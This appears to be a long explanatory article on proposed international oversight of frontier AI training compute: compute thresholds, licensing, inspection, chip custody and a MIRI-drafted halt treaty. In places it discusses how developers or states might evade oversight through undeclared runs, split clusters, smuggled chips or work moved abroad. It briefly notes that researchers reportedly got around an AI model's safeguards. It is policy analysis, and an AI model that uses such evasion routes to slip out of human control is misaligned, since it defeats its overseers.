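# Interim International Oversight of Frontier AI Training Compute

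## What is interim oversight of AI training compute?

Interim international oversight of frontier AI training compute is a proposed arrangement in which an international body would inspect, license or hold the computing power that developers use to train the most capable AI systems. Another arrangement would later replace it. No such institution exists as of December 2026. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed several designs, which differ mainly in how much control they would take from the companies and states that have it now.

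The closest measure in force is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, these developers must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the serious risks it poses and report incidents. The Act does not limit the size of training runs or require owners to give up their chips.

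### Why compute is the usual handle

In training, a developer builds a model's abilities by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. This takes algorithms, data and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy algorithms and data at almost no cost, but compute comes from chips that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. For that reason, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, picks compute as the most convenient lever for governments that want to act before a risky system exists.

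The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, by independent scientists, makes a fuller case for overseeing compute. It argues that compute is necessary for frontier training, meaning training at or near the scale of the most capable models of the day, and that the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large installations are detectable. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas nobody can withhold a published algorithm. Engineers can count operations, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. Few companies have the resources to do frontier training.

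A few companies dominate the production of AI chips, as the research institute Epoch AI describes in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch their finest features. The main exception is China's Huawei, which turned to a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

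*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this chain with the nuclear trade. Each dual-use good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

The finished chips go into very large data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest operating site in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's analysts locate data centers and estimate their size from satellite images, permits and company statements, and they expect about 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true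 value. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene requires $32 billion and more land than 450 soccer fields.

Most of this capacity is in the United States. The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), uses customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Other estimates differ somewhat because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had about 15%. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures electrical capacity and puts the United States' share at 67% in 2024.

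China's share is lower when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates, with wide uncertainty, that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total compute. A chip's location also does not determine who uses it, because cloud companies rent out capacity across borders. Still, on the customs-based figures, an agreement binding only the United States and China would cover about four fifths of the compute.

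### Measuring a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. For most language models a short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Erben and colleagues explain where the factor of six comes from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more for each parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters are counted.

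Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

How long that takes depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, can theoretically do nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second, but language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that because parts of the chip are idle until data or earlier results arrive. At 40%, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, the run takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days.

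An inspector could reach the same figure, 2.4 × 10²⁵, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that peak they achieve, and the duration of the run. This method requires no knowledge of the model's design. Erben and colleagues recommend it to regulators, partly because it lets companies keep their training methods private.

Both methods are approximate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. When outsiders must guess some inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers an error margin of 30%.

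The worked example also omits reinforcement learning, which follows the main phase of training. In this phase, the model produces many attempts at a task, and further training strengthens the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this phase separately, adding up the compute used to generate the attempts, run them through a reference model for comparison, and update the parameters. If the reference model is the same size, the total is about ten operations per parameter for every token generated, compared with six in the main phase. The formula also excludes inference, which is running the model after training. Some newer models gain much of their ability from long computation during inference, and Erben and colleagues accept that this has weakened the link between the compute used in the main training phase and what a model can do.

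Any rule that sets a compute threshold must therefore specify which compute counts toward it. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, but not the compute used for safety tests or failed experiments. It also excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into a smaller one, which is a sizeable omission if the aim is to track capability.

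A more basic difficulty is that satellites can see the sites built for the largest runs of 2026 but might miss a repeat of the largest runs of 2023. The 10,000 chips in the worked example would draw about 10 megawatts, using Epoch's round figure of about 1,000 watts per chip. That is a hundredth of the capacity at New Carlisle. Epoch generally tracks sites from about 100 megawatts upward and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. The world's stock of AI compute was equivalent to around 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the run would occupy about 0.05% of it for ten weeks. Yet the run would use 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

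Better methods make the problem worse, because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. Compute is therefore a good basis for overseeing frontier models but a poor one for overseeing models that reach abilities the frontier has already passed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Belfield concedes that the case for his proposals would weaken greatly if algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread a large run over many distant sites.

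### From reporting to custody

Proposals for international control of compute vary in strictness, and the lightest rely on reporting. The Centre for Future Generations wants the G7 countries to back a consortium, open to all states, that would keep a global compute registry. Owners of large clusters in member states would report where their chips are, how much capacity they have, when any of it changes hands, and who rents it and for what purpose. The consortium would use this information to write standards, but it could not forbid a training run.

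Licensing adds that power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute supplier would check that notice before granting access. Only registered developers could then rent or use large amounts of compute. In Belfield's version, regulators would start with simple notification, move on to a risk assessment, and perhaps end with prior approval of each frontier run, as they already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

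Inspection lets an outside body check what companies declare. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres and eventually visit them to see whether the machines match the paperwork and whether anyone has tampered with the chips. Belfield proposes placing an international agency over the national regulators and denying advanced chips to states without a certified regime.

These measures are forms of oversight, meaning the power to inspect, license or stop training while others own and run the chips. Custody means physical or technical control of the chips, so training cannot proceed without the custodian's consent. The UN board's brief mentions neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together, for computations too sensitive to run on either side's premises. Belfield's most ambitious scheme is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and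 private companies would gather frontier training into a few heavily secured facilities and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

The difference between oversight and custody matters most when a company disobeys. Under oversight, a company that ignores an order to stop can keep training until a government forces it to stop. Under custody, the custodian prevents the run from starting or shuts it down. This makes enforcement more certain, but it also gives whoever controls the custodian a power over the most capable AI systems that no inspector would have.

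### What makes the regime interim

An oversight regime is interim if its founders set it up on the understanding that another will replace it, either on a fixed date or once some condition is met. The transfer of control is the end of the interim regime's authority and the passage of that authority to someone else. Oversight on this scale is not inherently temporary. Belfield, for example, proposes an international agency that would grow step by step into a lasting regime like the one for nuclear energy.

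Control could pass to three kinds of recipient. It could pass to a permanent institution, and the Centre for Future Generations hopes that its registry will lay the groundwork for a multilateral organisation that manages access to compute. It could pass to states and companies, for example if a temporary ban on large training runs expired and companies went back to training under their own national laws. In a handoff, control would pass to AI systems, for example if a joint project came to trust its own models enough to let them decide on further training runs without a person approving each one. Writers can use "transition" to mean any of these, although a body fit to receive authority from a custodian has little in common with an AI system fit to receive it.

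Proponents of an interim regime usually want time for safety research and for building lasting institutions. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues for an international halt on frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". It thinks the present course of AI development will very likely end in catastrophe, and that the safety research could take decades. Even if catastrophe is less likely than MIRI thinks, lasting oversight would be slow to build compared with the possible growth in training compute. The UN board's scientists think that sophisticated verification built into chips would take a few years to develop and install widely, and Belfield notes that the nuclear regime took decades to establish. If frontier training compute kept doubling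 every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.

A common objection to interim oversight is that temporary powers tend to last. MIRI takes a version of this concern seriously. It compares four courses that governments might follow and rates the one it prefers, a halt, as low-risk for loss of control over AI, misuse and war, but only as middling for "bad lock-in", meaning harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. These ratings are one advocacy group's judgement, not measurements, but the middling rating is significant because MIRI has every reason to present a halt favourably. The concern also grows the longer the research takes, because an authority that has to wait decades for its condition to be met will have outlasted most of the governments that agreed to it.

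## Could inspectors oversee training that companies still run?

Belfield proposes four institutions to oversee frontier training: national regulation tied to training compute, an international agency that inspects it, an agreement on chip exports that gives states a reason to take part, and a joint project of the United States and its allies. Only the joint project would end frontier training by separate companies.

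### From national rules to an international agency

Belfield starts from four duties that governments had begun to place on developers by 2024: notifying the government before a frontier run, describing their security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. He expects each duty to become stricter.

- Notification would grow into a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the planned run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already submit such cases.
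- Descriptions of security would give way to fixed standards. The research institute RAND grades the protection of a model's weights, its trained parameters, from level 1 to level 5. In 2024 no company had reached level 3, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs, let alone the levels meant to stop states.
- Reports on data centres would lead to audits of them.
- Test results would feed a "release gate", where a regulator decides whether the company may put the model into use.

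An International AI Agency would then hold the national regimes to a common standard. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful nuclear energy. His agency would do the same three jobs for frontier AI, so it would have a duty to spread the benefits as well as to prevent harm. He proposes five phases:

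1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, evaluate the newest frontier models. Belfield expected this to happen in 2025.
2. The institutes build a network for sharing data and running joint tests.
3. Governments use the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 to agree on risk thresholds and common safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins. At first this means comparing what companies do with what they promised. Later it includes remote checks on chips that do not reveal what the chips are computing.
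5. Inspectors try out visits to the largest data centres, perhaps checking randomly chosen racks for tampering.

Inspection comes last because it also came late in the nuclear case. According to Belfield, the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states settled its model agreement on inspections.

By late 2026 the early phases were shaky. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House official, cites reports that staff at the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, spent much of that spring's crisis over Anthropic's Mythos models under a stop-work order. The order barred them even from contacting other government agencies. Auditing firms also want a globally recognised benchmark to test models against, but none exists yet, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* (November 2026). In 2026 the think tank IFP was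 still recommending that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

Regroup Playbook suggests civil aviation as a better model than nuclear control, because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. Belfield discusses an earlier proposal along these lines by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify states. An agency on the nuclear model would also monitor individual companies and data centres. Certifying states is less intrusive, but the international body would get most of its information about a company from the national regulator whose work it is supposed to judge. Unlike the IAEA, the aviation body also has no treaty that restricts exports to states outside the system.

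### Chips as the reason to join

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would copy this rule by barring members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the International AI Agency had not found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could regain access.

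The agreement would develop in four phases. First, members would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. Second, members would add random audits and a chain of custody, a paper trail that makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing. Third, manufacturers would build controls into the chips. These could verify a chip's location, limit how many chips a user can link into a cluster, or stop a chip from working unless an outside party keeps renewing its permission. Members would not withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency until the fourth phase.

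If a chip stops working unless an outsider approves its use, that outsider has custody of it in the technical sense, even though the chip never leaves the company's building. The permission mechanism could therefore turn an inspection regime into a custody regime as companies replaced their old chips, even if no government had set up a custodian.

Belfield expects the threat of losing access to advanced chips to be effective because the chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a developer cut off from them soon falls behind. A government could also use this threat domestically by allowing only compliant developers to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. The side effects should be small, since he and his co-authors estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

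He also accepts that the agreement would have drawbacks. It would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less compute. It would also divide the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent this. "Chips for Peace", a similar scheme in Lawfare, would soften the division by committing members to share the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out.

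Belfield's joint project goes further than oversight. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which American allies share the costs and receive access according to what they contribute. The project would start with a pilot, and later investment would depend on the results. He rates the joint project above purely corporate or national ones for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but below them for feasibility.

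### A treaty with the power to pause

Belfield's agency would mostly set standards and check that they are met. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give inspectors more authority. Above a compute threshold, developers would undergo audits of the model, the company's information security, and its governance, meaning how it makes and supervises decisions about risk. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

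The threshold determines how many developers the treaty covers. Scholefield and colleagues review earlier proposals for international agreements and find thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP, from the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty uses 10²³, and Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴. National rules have tended to be looser. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, used 10²⁶. The table converts these figures into hardware, assuming H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.

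| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023 | 100,000 |

At the strictest threshold, running a single chip for a month would bring its owner under the treaty, and no inspectorate could visit every such owner. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the treaty would cover only a handful of companies.

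The proposals also differ on which way the threshold should move. Belfield wants it to rise so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. Many of the treaty proposals would lower it to account for better algorithms. Raising the threshold keeps the inspectors' workload manageable, but it releases each generation of abilities from oversight once the frontier has moved on. Keeping those abilities under oversight by lowering the threshold would mean inspecting more and more developers. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the figure at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute regulation, favour a review every couple of months.

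### One training run under inspection

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The training run would require 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the formula for training compute, which is above every threshold in the table. It would take about 87 days on 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. A regime that combined Belfield's rules with the treaty would work roughly as follows.

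Before training starts, the company declares the run's size, location and purpose to the national regulator and submits a safety case. Auditors can examine the company's security and governance at this stage, since neither requires a finished model. Security matters because a pause does not bind anyone who steals the model weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the American elections of November 2026, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. The regulator then approves the run, asks for changes or refuses.

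During the run, auditors compare usage reports from the data centre with the declaration. If the site is using 150,000 chips instead of the declared 100,000, they ask why and may visit. Evaluators test partly trained versions of the model as they appear. If the results alarm them, the network of institutes can order a pause. The company then stops the run and stores the unfinished model, but it keeps the chips and can use them for other work. If the run finishes, the model goes through another round of tests before release.

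The decision to pause would often rest on ambiguous evidence. Scholefield and colleagues note that slightly rewording a test can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be of little help to an amateur who wants to build a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests that leave policymakers in little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help, but such a trial could easily outlast the training run. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to supply positive evidence of safety. If the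 tests on day 40 are inconclusive, the run continues under a rule that requires proof of danger and stops under one that requires proof of safety. The treaty's drafters would have to choose between these rules, and then decide what the institutes must find before they lift a pause.

### The inspector who arrives too late

All of this assumes that the company declares its run. If it does not, inspectors without custody of the chips have to detect the run from its traces, and they may find it only after the model has been trained. An order to stop would then achieve little, because copying the weights takes far less time than training them.

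This is more serious the faster the run can finish. Suppose auditors receive monthly usage reports. If the secret run uses 100,000 chips, the first report arrives at about the time the run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the authorities have eight weeks left to stop it. But the largest data centre of late 2026, at New Carlisle, has enough power for about a million H100s. If the company could use the whole site at the same efficiency, the run would take less than nine days and could start and finish between two reports. As clusters grow, periodic reporting becomes less useful, and inspectors would need continuous monitoring or people on site.

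An episode in June 2026 showed that a government can halt an AI system without custody, but also that it may act late. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 returned only after 18 days. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. But it stopped the use of models that were already finished, and it came only after security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around their safeguards. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended the restrictions. Hyperdimensional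 complained at the time that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to obtain approval. The government could pause a system, but it lacked the audits and published standards that the treaty would attach to that power.

Belfield's answer to the problem of lateness is that chip supply gives governments leverage before a breach. A company has a reason not to start a secret run if it knows it would lose access to the next generation of chips. Deterrence of this kind fails against a developer that values the forbidden model more than future chips, as it might if it expected the model to give it a decisive lead. The chips it already owned would keep working unless they contained the permission mechanism.

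The leverage is also uneven. It is strongest against states that import their chips and weakest against the United States, where most frontier training takes place. Belfield notes that American allies control essential parts of the supply chain and could in principle withhold them, but he doubts that they could hold out for long, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. Export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, so the threat of losing access would put less pressure on it, though the agreement could offer to relax the controls in return for compliance. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. The controls themselves may not last. In 2024 Belfield expected them to, because both American parties supported them, but in November 2026 Wiblin wrote that there were probably majorities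 in Congress for "restoring and strengthening" them, which implies that they had weakened.

A state that cannot be compelled to take part through control of chips needs another reason to do so. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its sequel in the online journal Just Security, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. These arguments add to Belfield's plan a case for including the rival he expects to stay outside it. The problem of lateness remains, because a state that gains from mutual restraint still needs to know promptly if the other side stops.

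Other proposals would shorten the delay by placing inspectors inside the companies. An article in AI Frontiers from August 2026 argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies now, without waiting for new verification technology. An American plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would station independent examiners in the companies, modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. In a small step toward this, frontier companies have started to give independent evaluators the same access as staff to test their models, according to Regroup Playbook. A resident examiner could notice preparations for an undeclared run, such as a large block of chips set aside with no stated purpose, before training began. This would help only at companies that admit examiners, and an examiner could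 report the run but would need a government to stop it.

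## How would an international halt on large training runs work?

Under a halt, governments agree in advance on an amount of training compute that no developer may exceed. Inspectors therefore don't have to decide in the middle of a run whether the evidence justifies a pause, as they often would under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a full legal text for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until development no longer carries catastrophic risks.

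The draft defines superintelligence as a system that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, so states would also have to prevent work that "materially advance[s]" towards it. The coalition would presume that any developer that exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

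### From a compute cap to a full agreement

The training limit comes from an older, much shorter draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. The treaty would have entered into force after two ratifications. Members would have declared their large concentrations of advanced chips, but the draft set no minimum size or deadline. It also left creating an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

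In 2025 MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argued that governments should build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and then use it to halt frontier work. The November 2025 agreement describes those means in detail. It keeps Miotti's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and adds governing bodies, a precise rule on which chips to declare, monitoring of chip factories, and limits on research.

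The 2025 agreement also drops one of the prohibitions in Miotti's 2023 treaty, which would have banned possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. Read literally, that would have taken GPT-4 out of service. The 2025 agreement lets people keep using existing models, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them and no government could recall every copy.

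### What developers could still train

The agreement sorts training runs by size.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the run beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

The ceiling is far below the frontier, at about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025, so new models would have to be smaller than many already in use. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Nobody can say which training run would be dangerous, so he and his co-authors set the limit well below the level at which they expect danger.

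The ban would probably rule out some harmless and useful models, since developers have already trained many above 10²⁴ FLOP without causing a catastrophe. The drafters accept that the agreement gives up beneficial capabilities, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. The agreement also lets the coalition exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for runs above the ceiling.

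Since better methods would let capabilities grow under a fixed limit on compute, the agreement also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways of spreading training across sites outside the monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

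Officials would classify each restricted project as "controlled" or "banned". States would monitor controlled research and open it to international review. Nobody in a member state could conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research, or help with it abroad. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November 2025 wording restricts less research, but it requires officials to judge beforehand whether an idea would improve AI "significantly" or cut its cost "dramatically". Researchers often cannot tell this until they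 try the idea.

Enforcement would rely partly on monitoring researchers, since few people have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview the researchers. These measures suit large projects at known companies. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and such a group could easily escape notice.

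### Moving 200 chips into a monitored facility

The chip rules apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, whether the chips are at one site or connected by a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Under the drafters' optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the 40% rate used in earlier examples, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years.

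A company with 200 H100s in its own server room could reach the ceiling in less than five months at that slower rate, so its cluster is worth monitoring even though it is tiny by industry standards.

The company would first declare the chips to its government. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the government would have to give a register of all such clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, identifying marks and connections, and the government would update it at least every 90 days. It would be a violation to split the cluster into groups of 16 to avoid declaring it.

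Next, the chips would move, though those in data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if the owners installed security and monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 would have to join others in a supervised facility. The government would give 14 days' notice of the transfer, the Technical Body would approve it, and inspectors could watch. The company would still own its chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

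Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and other tools to check what the chips in the new facility were doing. They could also require slow network connections between the chips. Training a large model needs far more communication between chips than running a finished one, so slow connections would hinder the first but still allow the second. If inspectors could not establish that the chips were doing permitted work, the company would have to switch them off.

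The company could keep running an existing chatbot for its customers. It could also train small models, below 10²² FLOP, without permission. A new model of 10²³ FLOP, which would take the company's chips about two weeks to train, would need permission. The Technical Body would examine the code and data, and the company could use only training methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The Technical Body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the results were worrying.

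The chips would remain privately owned, but inspectors would come close to having custody of them. The approvals and the slow connections would give inspectors physical and technical control over whether a large run could start. Inspectors would also control disposal, since a broken chip would count as working until the Technical Body certified its destruction.

The agreement gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but in an appendix the drafters expect the search for the smallest, those of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, to take up to two years. Many honest states would therefore miss the legal deadline for these clusters, which would make it harder to tell them apart from states that were hiding chips. The drafters expect to bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.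 Most chips are in large data centres, so most of the world's capacity would come under monitoring early.

### Two states with a veto

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the coalition and could add members later. Every Council member would have to agree to any new decision, and each could veto decisions by the Technical Body. The Technical Body's Director-General could change the compute limits, the 16-chip rule or the research restrictions immediately if delay posed a security risk, but these changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. The Council could also amend the agreement. Other states could suggest amendments and attend review conferences every three years, but could not vote.

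A state that suspected another of a breach would first ask it for an explanation. The other state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

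Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Under the agreement, except in an emergency, they would be a last resort after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that used them would have to state publicly what it was attacking and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

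The voting rule undermines this process in the most important case, when China or the United States is suspected of a violation. A challenge inspection requires consensus on the Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the companion draft, inspections need only a majority vote of a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. That removes the veto, but it would also let other countries outvote China and the United States. Scher and colleagues deliberately give those two countries control because no agreement would work without them.

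The draft partly compensates by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services and everything the Technical Body collects. It also lets any member take Protective Actions on credible evidence, and the Council reviews those actions afterwards. Enforcement between the two leading powers would therefore depend less on the Council than on what each could learn about the other and was prepared to do in response.

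A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It is unclear who would make the United States do this, since most of the world's AI compute is there. For governments that worry about withdrawals, Scher and colleagues mention the option of a stronger safeguard, a kill switch that would let each of the two powers permanently shut down the other's clusters.

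### What if some states stay outside?

A halt binds only the states that accept it, so the least cautious states could take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Governments that foresee this may refuse to join. Researchers could also move to countries outside the agreement, and members could secretly do forbidden work there.

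MIRI replies that the coalition does not need every state to join, because the United States, China and their close allies could deny outsiders new AI chips and the machines that make them. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders could still rent computing power from members, but inspectors would monitor the rented chips. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research in any country, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest.

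Member states would get benefits such as access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses and, for poorer countries, help with costs. States that stayed out would face trade restrictions, and sabotage or attack if they tried to build superintelligence. Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the coalition as a defensive military alliance and points to former enemies that joined forces against an urgent common threat.

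The reply is convincing about new chips, because so few companies make the essential parts that a state cut off by all of them would struggle to build a competitive supply chain. It is less convincing about existing chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 18% of AI compute has ended up outside the United States and China. If that share applies to a world stock equivalent to 20 million H100s, the rest of the world has the equivalent of about 3.6 million. A state or group of states with 3% of those could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

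MIRI recognises this problem and says it is "vital" that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Its claim is therefore that the coalition can do without many states, but only if nearly all those with large data centres are members.

Smuggling would be a further problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower number would be enough for the same 10²⁶ FLOP run. A coalition that included China would remove the main reason for this smuggling, but the figures show that people can evade export controls on a large scale.

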